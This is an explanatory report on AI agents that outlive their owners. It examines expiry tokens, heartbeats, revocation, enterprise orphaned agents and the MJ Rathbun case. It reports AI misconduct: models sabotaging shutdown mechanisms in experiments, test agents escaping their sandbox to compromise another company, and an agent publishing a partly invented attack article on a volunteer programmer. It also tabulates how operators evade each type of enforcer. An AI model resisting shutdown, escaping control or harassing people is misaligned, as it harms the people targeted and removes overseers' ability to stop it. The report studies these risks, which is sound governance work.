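# Whether tethering AI agents to owners stops neglect but not deliberate release

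## What a tether is and how an agent loses its owner

A tether is any mechanism or rule that ties the continued operation of an AI agent to a person or organisation responsible for it. Examples include an access credential that expires unless the owner renews it and a timer that shuts a program down after a week without word from its owner. Researchers and lawyers proposed many versions during 2026, often to deal with agents that keep running after everyone responsible for them has left. This report examines the claim that tethers can handle this kind of neglect but can do little about a person who releases an agent on purpose.

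The claim matters because most existing control over agents depends on an owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper that presents a fictional technical standard from the year 2035, argues that today's logging, oversight, incident response and liability all depend on a human who funds the agent, sets its objective and answers for the consequences. Without that human, the law offers little other means of control. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it gives no public authority the power to use it.

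A tether stops an agent unless somebody acts to keep it running. This makes it appealing for agents that nobody is watching, because a stop button works only if somebody presses it. Whether a tether also works against a hostile owner depends on who controls the mechanism that stops the agent.

### Agents, operators and models

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions over time without a person approving each one. Perez bases much of the legal argument on the separation between the model and the program. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program, which holds the email account, sends the email. Ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will therefore halt the program, whatever the model produces.

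The operator, or owner, is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and can stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. It wakes on a schedule or a trigger, reads new information and acts. The agent stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it, and it works the same way after the purpose lapses or the person who set it up leaves.

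Agents also differ in where the model runs. Many operators rent access to a model that runs on its provider's computers. The operator's program sends it requests over the internet through an account that the provider can close. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters (the "weights", or the numbers that make up the network) are publicly available. An agent is self-hosted when its operator runs such a model on hardware they control, so no model provider can cut off access by closing an account.

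### Expiry, heartbeat and revocation

Expiry usually works through a token, a piece of data that an agent presents to show what it may do. The issuer writes an end time into the token and signs it. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the service receiving the request checks the signature and refuses the token if it has expired. To keep working, the agent has to get a new token from the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a version in which tokens last about five minutes. If the issuer withdraws permission, the agent can't get a new token, so it keeps its authority for at most about five minutes after the withdrawal. Repeatedly going back to the issuer slows the agent down.

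A five-minute token does not detect a missing owner, though. Software refreshes the token, so an agent can keep running months after its owner has died. Expiry catches neglect only if a person has to do the renewing. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions the purpose requires, and a date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The two kinds of expiry complement each other. A short lifetime renewed by software ensures that withdrawn permissions stop working quickly, and a longer one renewed by a person, say, every 90 days, eventually reveals that an owner is missing. Even the longer one fails if somebody approves every renewal request without reading it.

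A heartbeat is a signal that an agent or its operator sends at regular intervals to show that it is still present. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft that Gosmar, Coin and colleagues published in October 2026, specifies one way to do this. Each deployment of agents has a status server, normally a web service that the operator runs. When an agent registers with the server, it declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds, and it must then send at least one message per interval. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals (150 seconds for an agent that declared 60), it marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies whoever is watching the dashboard. The factor of 2.5 leaves room for one lost message and some network delay. After a further period of silence, for which the draft recommends 24 hours, the server may treat the agent as offline and discard its live state. If an unreachable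 agent reports again, the server lists it in whatever state the new message gives, or as online if the message gives none.

All of this updates a record without stopping a process. The dashboard will show an agent as unreachable if it loses its connection to the status server, even if it is working normally everywhere else. Gosmar and colleagues also consider an agent compromised by an attacker, which can keep sending well-formed heartbeats indefinitely. If the operator revokes the agent's reporting credential, the server rejects its messages and lists it as unreachable, but the revocation does not affect the agent's other accounts or the program itself. Whoever runs other software can choose to have it react to the change, for instance by no longer sending the agent work.

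The protocol's heartbeat runs from the agent to the operator's server, so it detects agents that have died. But an abandoned agent that still works passes every check, including the optional one for agents that are alive but making no progress. Detecting a dead or departed owner requires a heartbeat from the operator, who confirms at intervals that they are still there, and something that halts the agent when the confirmations stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) mentions credentials that need a heartbeat to renew, and notes that they limit how long an agent's authority lasts after it loses its controller.

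Revocation is the withdrawal of permission before the expiry date. Someone with the authority to revoke a credential tells the issuer, which marks it invalid, and services that check with the issuer start to refuse it. Services that check tokens offline, by signature and date alone, cannot detect the change, and revocation in that setting is extremely hard or even impossible, according to the capability-token proposal. Software can also trigger a revocation. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for logging agents in to other services, the triggers include the expiry of the agent's mandate, an administrator's decision and a break in the chain of records of the agent's actions. When the company's identity system revokes an agent's access, the design destroys the matching cryptographic keys.

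Two difficulties remain even when the issuer is involved. First, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* points out that revoking an agent's token may not stop what the agent has already used it to do, such as obtain another token, start a long-running job, or prepare an operation that completes without checking the token again. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of agents in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it. Second, revocation usually starts with somebody noticing a problem, and the person best placed to notice a problem with an abandoned agent is the owner who has left. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a company record an owner and an operator for each agent at registration, which at least gives a colleague somewhere to start. It also separates revocation from deletion,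 so that a retired agent's records remain available for later inquiry.

### The signal and the enforcer

Every tether has two parts, a signal and an enforcer. The signal shows whether the tether holds or has lapsed, and it can be an end date, a missed heartbeat, or an entry on a revocation list. The enforcer is the party or component that stops or refuses the agent when the signal changes. The Agent Status Protocol provides almost nothing except the signal. A monthly bill for a rented model has both parts, although nobody designed it as a tether. The payment is the signal, and the provider that suspends the account is the enforcer.

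Proposals tend to describe signals in detail and enforcers only briefly. An enforcer can be located in any of four places, and who can interfere with it depends greatly on which one.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a time limit on each agent's life, so that orphaned agents shut down automatically. The simplest way to enforce the limit is a timer in the agent's own code. This costs almost nothing to build, but it is also the easiest form of enforcement to defeat, possibly by the agent itself. In experimental evidence collected by Perez, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, the worst of them in up to 97% of runs. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions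 that rank above anything a user types. These set-ups were stylised. In a benchmark built from realistic and benign situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, and there is no base rate for agents in ordinary use. Perez's conclusion that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter still seems sound. The same reasoning applies to people, since anyone who can edit the program can delete the timer.

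The next possible enforcer is the machine the agent runs on. An operating system, a scheduler or a hosting company can kill a process regardless of what the process contains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests limiting, at this level, how many sub-agents may run at once and how much they may consume, to reduce the damage when sub-agents outlive the agent that started them. How independent this enforcer is depends on who controls the machine. The operator's own computer offers no more protection than the operator's own code, but on a rented server the hosting company can also stop the agent.

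The third place is the issuer of the agent's credentials. When the issuer refuses a renewal, the program keeps running but loses whatever the credential gave it access to, such as the company's files, a payment account or the model itself. Refusal doesn't affect an agent that never needed the credential. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, such controls work when the issuer mediates every use and the controls also cover derived credentials and operations already accepted.

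The last place is with the parties the agent deals with, such as websites, banks, shops and other agents. They can refuse an agent that has no valid tether. Their refusal does not stop the process either, and it is effective only if enough of them check. Where many agents need the same service, a refusal by its provider alone has a large effect.

| Where the enforcer sits | What it does when the tether lapses | How a hostile operator gets round it |
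| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own code | Ends the program | Edits the code |
| The machine it runs on | Kills the process | Uses their own hardware, or moves to another host |
| The issuer of its credentials | Refuses renewal | Issues the credentials themselves, or does without them |
| The parties it deals with | Refuse to deal with it | Finds others that do not check, or passes the agent off as a person |

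### Neglect, release and escape

Negligent abandonment means that an agent keeps running because its operator forgot it, left, died or ceased to exist. Such an operator doesn't edit the timer out of the code, move the agent to another machine, set up a private source of credentials or look for websites with lax checks. All four enforcers therefore stay in place, and any one of them may be enough to stop the agent.

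That holds only if somebody tethered the agent beforehand, and the people most likely to forget an agent are plausibly the least likely to have given it an expiry date. Preventing neglect therefore depends in practice on whether the tool that creates an agent adds an expiry date by default and whether a person has to decide to renew it.

In deliberate detachment, an operator sets an agent running so that nobody, including the operator, is accountable for it. Some people say openly that they want to do this. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports conversations with several of them, some well-resourced, whose motives ranged from performance art to a conviction that computation can never be unsafe. Such an operator can remove every enforcer within their own control, starting with the timer. If they self-host the agent on an open-weight model, they also control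 the machine and the model, and there is no provider account to suspend. The remaining enforcers are the other people who provide what the agent needs, such as access to a website, a payment network's service or, if the operator uses one, a rented server.

A third way for an agent to lose its owner is escape, when it gets out of its operator's control against the operator's wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their isolated environment, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were still running on OpenAI's own computers. Hyperdimensional observes that because the agents never copied their weights elsewhere, someone could have found the hardware and cut the power as a last resort. If they had copied themselves to other machines, they would have resembled released agents in most respects, except that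 their operator would have been helping to find them.

An enforcer has to be out of reach of whoever is trying to keep the agent running. In an escape, that is the agent itself, so a company can run the enforcer on its own servers as long as the agent can't access it. In a deliberate release, it is the operator, whether a company or a hobbyist, so the enforcer has to run on servers the operator doesn't control. In cases of neglect, nobody is trying to keep the agent running, so even a crude timer can work.

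Neglect and release are not always easy to tell apart. An owner might pay for years of computing in advance because it was convenient, and then lose interest. The agent will still stop when the date comes if the owner left the enforcers in place, regardless of how the owner felt about it. But if the owner removed them, even for convenience, the agent is as hard to stop as one released out of malice.

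### Zittrain's version of the worry

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of internet law at Harvard, brought the problem to a general audience early, in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (The Atlantic, July 2, 2024). He warned that agents may end up like space junk without a framework that settles who set them going and on what authority anyone may turn them off. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes up this comparison, the article's best known, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the article for its picture of agents doing broad harm online.

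In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024), a podcast by Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, he explained the reasoning that October. He said that agents work out their own steps towards a general goal, act outside the chat window, and can be "set-it-and-forget-it". Most services need somebody to keep paying, and the regular payment is both a checkpoint and a way to trace the service to a person. An agent's operator can remove that checkpoint by buying ten years of computing in advance and then disappearing. In one of his examples, a curse, somebody pays $500 for an agent to make a named person miserable wherever that person appears online, and then forgets the grudge. The harm is deliberate at first but continues through neglect, and the target would not notice the change.

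He proposed three remedies. One was a legal duty on agents to serve the interests of the people they represent, which is not relevant to ownerless agents. Another was that an agent should pause after a certain number of steps until a human revives it. He borrowed this idea from internet routing, where each packet of data has a "time to live", a limit on how many times routers may pass it on (about 256, by his account), so that misdirected packets don't circulate forever. The third was a label on agents' network traffic, like a license plate, that would provide a way to reach the person or process behind the agent without necessarily publishing a name.

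The routing analogy is a good one, but routers enforce a packet's time to live, and the sender of a stray packet does not own the routers along its path. Zittrain did not say who would count an agent's steps. If the agent's own program counts them, the limit binds only operators who leave the counter in. He partly anticipated this problem. He thought most agents might come from large consumer platforms, where labels would be practical. For a "weird bespoke agent" from somewhere else, he relied on the suspicion of the businesses it approached. For example, a pizza company might decline an order for a thousand pizzas from an agent without a plate. This moves enforcement from the agent to the parties it deals with. He also suggested capping the liability of those who label their agents, which gives operators a reason to label only if they expect to be found and sued.

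### An example with invented numbers

How much the gap matters depends on quantities that are hard to observe, but an example with entirely invented numbers shows which of them matter.

Suppose 1,000 agents lose their owners in a year, 900 through neglect and 100 because their operators released them on purpose. If 80% of the neglected agents have a tether and it works 95% of the time, tethers stop 900 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 684 of them. They stop none of the released agents, because the operators removed the tethers. Counted by agents, the policy looks good because it stops 68% of the total.

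If a neglected agent does one unit of harm and a released agent does 20, total harm without the tether is 900 + (100 × 20) = 2,900 units. The tether prevents 684 of these, or about 24%. Even a perfect tether on every neglected agent would prevent only 900 units, or 31%.

The result depends heavily on the multiple of 20. If released agents do no more harm than neglected ones, the tether prevents 68% of the total, and the share stays above half until a released agent does about 4.7 times the harm of a neglected one. The multiple could be high, since a person who removes every means of stopping an agent may also have chosen a harmful task for it. It could also be low, since a released agent that is somebody's art project may do very little, while a neglected agent inside a large company may hold credentials for the company's systems. The split between 900 neglected and 100 released agents could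 also change. If tethers are a nuisance, some operators will remove them for convenience, and their agents will count as released if they are later forgotten.

On the same figures, extending the tether from 80% of neglected agents to all of them, still at 95% reliability, would stop another 171 agents and prevent 171 units of harm. Stopping nine of the 100 released agents would prevent more harm, 180 units.

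## Company agents whose owners have left

A sales analyst builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code, and sets it to update customer records every night. Six months later the analyst resigns. The IT department disables the analyst's account and cancels the software licences, but the agent still updates the records that night. Obsidian Security's *Orphaned and Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026) describes a case much like this one. Obsidian calls an agent "orphaned" if it still operates after its creator's account has gone, and it sells software for finding such agents.

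Tethers should work well for these agents, because the company controls most of the credentials they use and the personnel department knows exactly when each owner left.

### Why closing the account does not stop the agent

Large employers manage access through a joiner-mover-leaver process. They create accounts for people who join, adjust them for people who change jobs and close them for people who leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that service accounts, which are logins for programs, are created outside this process. For example, a project team creates a service account, gives it standing access to a customer database and forgets about it when the project ends.

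Whether an agent keeps running after its owner leaves depends first on whose login it uses. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran in January 2026. Agents used an application's identity at 52% of their organisations, a shared service account at 43%, an identity of their own at 36% and a human user's identity at 31%. Many organisations used several of these arrangements at once. Only agents using a human user's identity depend on a person's account. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared API keys, which are in effect long passwords for programs. Cancelling a shared key to stop one agent also cuts off every other program that uses it.

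Even an agent that acts as its creator may keep working after the creator leaves. When someone connects an agent to an outside service, the service typically gives the agent its own token, which the agent uses from then on. Disabling the person's work account does not necessarily cancel that token. Obsidian also describes a "maker mode", in which an agent acts with its creator's permissions no matter who uses it. If the creator administered the company's Salesforce database, a colleague with no access to Salesforce can still use the agent to get customer records long after the creator has left.

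Sometimes the agent does break. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that automated workflows can fail if their connections belong to the departed user's account. It treats this as a fault and explains how to keep the workflow running by adding a new co-owner. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* describes a "half-decommissioned" agent, for which an administrator has disabled the account that provides its mailbox and presence in the company chat but left its underlying identity enabled. Colleagues no longer see the agent, but it can still obtain tokens and act.

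### How common it is

Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell a remedy. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports measurements by the security firm Arrakis on its own customers' systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published a larger survey, which the vendor Token Security commissioned, paid for and helped to write. The main independent source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which a group based mostly at universities documented 30 widely used agent products.

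| Source | Sample and method | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pogorelec, on Arrakis's data | Thousands of agents in customers' live systems, over 12 weeks | 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, 44% not in 180; 19% used keys or tokens that never expire |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year; 21% had a formal process for retiring agents |
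| Help Net Security | Survey of 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 15% were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unintended |
| Obsidian Security | Anecdotes about two unnamed companies | One found 377 agents it had not known about; another had 2,500 before it kept any inventory |
| Staufer and colleagues | Public documentation and developers' comments for 30 products, to the end of 2025 | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent; 4 that run autonomously document none |

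Arrakis measured dormancy, so none of these figures is the share of running agents whose owner has left. An agent that prepares a quarterly report looks dormant after 60 days even if its owner still works at the company, while the departed analyst's agent runs every night and never looks dormant. Dormant agents still matter because an outsider may be able to start them. About a quarter of those Arrakis found would start if they received an unsigned request from outside the company, and would act with whatever access they still had.

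The Alliance's headline is that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but that is the share that reported discovering some during the previous year. It includes companies that found only one agent and leaves out those that never searched. The figure for formal retirement processes is probably more informative, although a company without a formal process may still retire some agents informally.

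Staufer and colleagues had no product to sell, but they studied products, not the agents that customers had left behind. Four of the 30 products had no documented way to stop an agent: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The researchers read documentation and did not test the products, so these four may still have a stop button. On business platforms, the only choice is sometimes to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so an administrator who wants to remove one abandoned agent might have to switch off colleagues' working agents too. Twelve of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit, which makes an abandoned agent harder to spot.

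Any company that has a list of its agents with their owners and a list of disabled accounts could easily get a better measurement by counting its known orphans, the agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. Vendors already sell this comparison as a remedy, and it would be useful if someone, preferably not a vendor, published the results across many companies.

### Owners, short credentials and searches

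The usual remedy is to give each agent a named owner and credentials that expire quickly, confirm periodically that the agent is still needed, and search for agents whose owners have left. Microsoft's version is a well-documented example of how these parts work together.

Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities, requires every agent to have a sponsor, who is responsible for decisions on renewal, extension and removal. The sponsor can be a group, in which case every member has a sponsor's rights, and possibly no member feels responsible. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, when a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft elsewhere lists this transfer among the tasks an administrator configures, so it may not happen everywhere. The agent keeps its permissions,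 but nobody tells the manager about the transfer unless an administrator has set up notifications. The record then lists a current employee as the responsible person, even though that employee may never have heard of the agent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends issuing credentials that last only minutes, granting permissions for each task instead of standing access, and reviewing programs' access on the same schedule as people's. Short lifetimes alone don't show whether an agent's owner has left, though, because software renews the credentials.

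Confirmation by the owner is newer. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists preview features that let a company require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with grace periods before any penalty. A separate inactivity policy notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Administrators have to switch this policy on, and it would never affect the analyst's agent, which runs every night. Sensibly, the design makes an agent easier to stop than to restart, since a sponsor can disable it but needs an owner or administrator to turn it back on.

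The most direct remedy is to search for these agents. *AI Agents*, a catalogue entry for Microsoft's security-monitoring product Sentinel, describes a hunting query that finds agents whose owners an administrator has disabled or removed. It works only if security staff think to run it. The recommended action is to assign a new active owner. That is reasonable for an agent the company depends on, but it also means that an agent nobody may want is kept by default.

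Obsidian proposes that closing a person's account trigger a check of every agent platform for agents that person created, and that the departure process stay open until someone has reassigned or retired each one. This seems the best of the remedies, because it relies on a date the company already records and requires a decision only when something has changed. It still requires each agent to be linked to a person. In May 2026 Obsidian complained that Copilot Studio still listed an agent as active months after its creator's account had closed. In September Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents automatically into Entra Agent ID, which should narrow the gap for agents built there but does not cover a script that the analyst left running on a server under a shared key.

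### Work that survives revocation

If the search succeeds and an administrator decides to retire the agent, its authority must be revoked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that this is harder for agents than for departing staff. While a person leaves a company once, the paper lists many events that may require ending an agent's authority, including the completion of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential, and signs of tampering with the agent's memory.

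The agent may also have handed work to others. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives an example in which an agent has made a reservation with an outside provider and queued a message for a remote worker, possibly another agent, to complete it. The administrator asks the agent to cancel and gets an acknowledgement, then revokes its token and sees its process exit. The acknowledgement, revocation and exit are all genuine, but the worker still completes the reservation because the queue had already accepted the message.

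Companies tend to rely on these signs. In the survey that Help Net Security reports, the most common ways to cut off an agent were disabling its identity and revoking its session tokens, and many companies also shut down the computing environment it runs in. Deleting the remote worker would stop the reservation, but the worker may also be doing legitimate jobs for another department.

The paper's solution has three steps. The issuer first retires the original grant of authority, so nobody can derive new permissions from it. Each service where an action would take effect then refuses anything that still relies on the retired grant. Finally, a coordinator matches every message sent against every message received, to check that no instruction is still in transit. A shared worker may continue only with a separate, valid authorisation from someone else. The process ends in one of three verdicts: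 authority under the grant has ended, it has not, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service fails to answer, the verdict is always the third, however long the coordinator waits.

The tests used 17 cases on a local ledger with no outside services. The late action went through in both runs that used cancellation alone, and in the single run that retired the grant without barriers at the services. It was refused in both runs that retired the grant with the barriers in place. These results support the logic, but they don't show how often real agents leave work behind.

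The guarantee also covers only services on a list drawn up before the shutdown. Someone could plausibly compile that list for a known agent with a careful owner, but the analyst who knew which services this agent used has left. The administrator may also be unable to reach any sub-agent that the agent started at another company. A sub-agent's access will eventually expire if nobody renews it, but expiry won't cancel a job already in a queue.

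### Renewal without anybody there

Most of the difficulties so far are failures to install the tether or to extend it far enough. But automatic renewal can defeat even a tether that works as designed, and the web has already had this problem with its certificates.

A website's certificate is a signed file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers check the signature and the expiry date, and warn visitors if the certificate has expired. When certificates lasted for years, somebody at the company had to buy a new one when one expired, prove control of the name and install the file. An expired certificate was often a sign that nobody was looking after the site.

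Certificate lifetimes then became much shorter. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer that opened to the public in 2015, chose 90 days, partly to limit the damage from stolen keys and partly to encourage automation. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers agree on the rules, cut the maximum to 200 days in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. A company with 100 sites could renew their certificates by hand when it only had to do so once a year. At 47 days it would need nearly 800 renewals a year, so it would install a program to handle them.

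That program runs on a schedule and requests a new certificate when the current one is close to expiring. The issuer replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. The program places the file, and the issuer checks it and sends the new certificate, without any person taking part. If the site's owner dies, the site will keep a valid certificate for as long as the server runs and the domain name remains registered. In 2025 Let's Encrypt stopped emailing reminders about expiring certificates, in part because many of its users had automated renewal.

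Short-lived web certificates limit how long a stolen key or an outdated record remains useful, as intended. But a valid certificate now shows that a machine controls the site, and is very little evidence that a person is attending to it. Shortening certificate lifetimes made this worse by making it less practical for people to renew them by hand.

Developers of agents face the same pressure to automate renewal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) notes that a long task can outlast the token an agent started with, so the agent needs a secure way to refresh it. An agent that works for weeks on tokens lasting minutes has to renew them thousands of times. Once a developer has automated that, automating the 90-day renewal is a small step, and a more tempting one if a missed renewal has ever stopped something important. A forgotten agent could then renew itself for years.

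Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee a proper review either. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. Renewals are especially prone to this, because refusing one may break something a colleague needs, while approving it changes nothing that day. A manager who has inherited 30 agents without being told, and must confirm by email that each is still required, has a strong incentive to approve them all. Owners could also have their own AI assistants answer the emails.

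### What attention costs

The natural response is to make owners think before they renew an agent's access. *Control 2.26*, part of a community guide to Microsoft's system, requires access to expire and a person to approve each renewal with a written business justification. The renewal form could also show what the agent did in the past month and require the owner to say who uses the results, with the agent suspended if the owner doesn't answer. The system would have to block bulk approval and reject justifications copied from the previous quarter, because hurried owners will reuse them.

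Reviewing agents regularly may take less time than it seems. Suppose a company has 2,500 agents, like one of Obsidian's examples, and each needs a ten-minute review every quarter. That makes 10,000 reviews and about 1,670 hours a year, which is roughly one full-time job, or a little over three hours each if the work is spread over 500 owners. The total is much larger if the company applies the same rule to every login that a program uses. *AI Identity* cites an analysis of 27 million such identities that found 144 for every human one. At ten minutes a quarter for each, every employee would spend 96 hours a year on reviews. A company would have to reserve quarterly reviews for agents with access to money or sensitive data, and accept weaker checks on the rest.

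Microsoft tells customers that they will have thousands or even millions of agents, too many to oversee manually, so governance must be automated. But in Microsoft (2026), a question-and-answer session in May, staff said that customers currently handle periodic reviews manually and that more automation would follow. Automating the reminder and the suspension would strengthen the tether. If the automation also answers the review question for the owner, the review will no longer detect that an owner is absent.

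Renewal deadlines can also stop agents that people need. If the analyst's agent shuts down because a new manager overlooked an email, the customer records go out of date and the manager gets the blame, whereas an orphan that runs harmlessly for another year causes no visible trouble. Companies will therefore tend to choose long grace periods and automatic succession. Suspending an agent for some months before deleting it reduces the harm from a mistaken stop and makes a strict deadline easier to accept. Tying the review to the owner's departure also helps. The agent would stop unless a new owner explicitly accepted it within, say, 30 days. This requires one real decision per departure, with periodic renewal as a backstop for owners who stay at the company but forget about their agents.

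### When the company itself dissolves

All these remedies require the employer to still exist. A dissolved company has no personnel department to report departures, no manager to take over an agent and no administrator to run the search.

In an orderly insolvency, a liquidator takes control of the company's accounts and contracts and can cancel them. The liquidator works from records, so an agent missing from the company's inventory will be missing from the liquidator's too. If the company lapses without a liquidator, perhaps nobody cancels anything.

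When a company dissolves, its agents stop mainly because its bills go unpaid. Unless the company had prepaid, the hosting company and the model provider suspend the company's accounts, which stops the agent and any program that was renewing its credentials. In this respect, an orphaned agent is less likely to keep running at a dissolved company than at a healthy one, which goes on paying for the departed analyst's agent indefinitely as a small item in a large invoice.

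Agents that someone else pays to run are the exception. A consultancy might build an agent inside a client's systems and then go out of business. The client pays for the computing and issued the credentials, so the agent keeps running, and the client may not know that the consultancy has closed. Only the client can revoke access, and an expiry date set by the client is very useful because it works without anyone at the consultancy. The same applies to keys that the dissolved company held for other firms' systems. They still work after the agent that used them has stopped, so whoever acquires an old server or backup may also get working keys.

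An organisation can also become inactive without formally closing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a fictional agent that belongs to a DAO, a group that runs itself through votes and funds recorded on a blockchain. The DAO's members have lost interest, but no liquidator steps in, and the agent keeps paying its bills from its own wallet.

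## MJ Rathbun, a hobby agent with an anonymous operator

When a hobbyist stops paying attention to their agent, there is no personnel department to notice, and often no record of who owns the agent. One well-documented example is MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an article in February 2026 attacking a volunteer programmer named Scott Shambaugh. For most of a week, nobody could find out who was running it.

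### The rejected code and the article

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He told the story in four blog posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib's volunteers had received so much poor AI-written code that they required a human to take part in every contribution and show that they understood it. When MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement through the code-sharing site GitHub, Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. He had also set the task aside for newcomers to practice on, and an agent would not benefit from the practice.

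The agent looked up his past work and personal information, then published an article of about 1,100 words on its own website accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Some of the article's details were invented. The agent later posted an apology, but the original article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that had become popular about two weeks earlier. As Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains, the program takes a goal from a user, breaks it into steps, and finds and installs the tools it needs. Users run it themselves and choose which model it calls. Shambaugh pointed out that no central party could shut these agents down, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

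The article appeared on February 11. Shambaugh published his own account the next day and asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Early the following week he was still asking everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article, and Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down. Its GitHub account soon went quiet. The agent was no longer running by March 9, when Weiss (2026) interviewed Shambaugh for an actuaries' magazine in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Shambaugh does not explain how the operator stopped it. The sequence suggests that the agent stopped because its operator agreed to stop it, and that for about six days Shambaugh had no one he could ask to do so.

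### How closely the operator was watching

The best independent evidence is a log of the agent's activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh compiled with a reader's help and described in his third post on The Shamblog. The agent worked at regular intervals around the clock for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. No person was typing every command throughout, but the log can't show whether somebody was reading along or stepping in occasionally. Shambaugh accepted in the interview with Weiss that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

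The operator's account adds some details, although nobody can verify it. Shambaugh quotes it in his fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reprints. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they ran it on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to their own files, and gave it its own accounts. They also switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did.

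The operator deliberately kept supervision light. They told the agent to create and manage its own scheduled jobs for checking GitHub mentions, finding projects, submitting code and answering comments. It also had to keep a blog, so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the agent told them about the angry reaction, they advised it to "act more professional".

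The agent's personality came from a plain-text file that the agent itself could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The operator said they did not know when some of the more combative lines were added or changed, even though the file required the agent to report any edit. If that is true, it is fairly good evidence of inattention.

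Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, but he had studied the case closely and gave evidence for each possibility. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the behaviour was plausible for an OpenClaw agent, but noted that an owner could easily prompt an agent to do the same thing while keeping full control.

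Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack makes little difference to the rest of the world, since personalised harassment now takes little effort either way. That seems right for a victim. The question matters more for the choice of tether, because a person who ordered the attack would have renewed every permission the agent needed to carry it out.

### Testing the tethers on this case

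In the most likely version of events, MJ Rathbun was neither neglected nor released. The operator was exchanging messages with it and had kept the power to stop it. But nobody else could hold the operator to account, and tethers designed for missing owners would have done little about this operator's inattention or anonymity.

The operator would probably have kept up a heartbeat, since they were already sending the agent questions such as "what code did you fix?" and one more short message would have been little trouble. Zittrain's proposal that an agent pause after a set number of steps would have interrupted the 59-hour stretch, possibly many times. But each pause would have required a decision from an operator who had told the agent not to ask. An irritated operator would probably have raised the limit or removed it.

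An expiry date would probably have come too late to prevent the article. In *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, bb88 quotes the operator describing "the last two weeks or so" with the agent, which would make it roughly a week old when it published the article. A 90-day permission would have lasted until about the beginning of May. Even a daily renewal could have missed the article, which came eight hours into a burst of work, and few people want to approve an autonomous agent three times a day. A short expiry might have stopped the agent sooner in the six days that followed, but only if the operator had let it lapse. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

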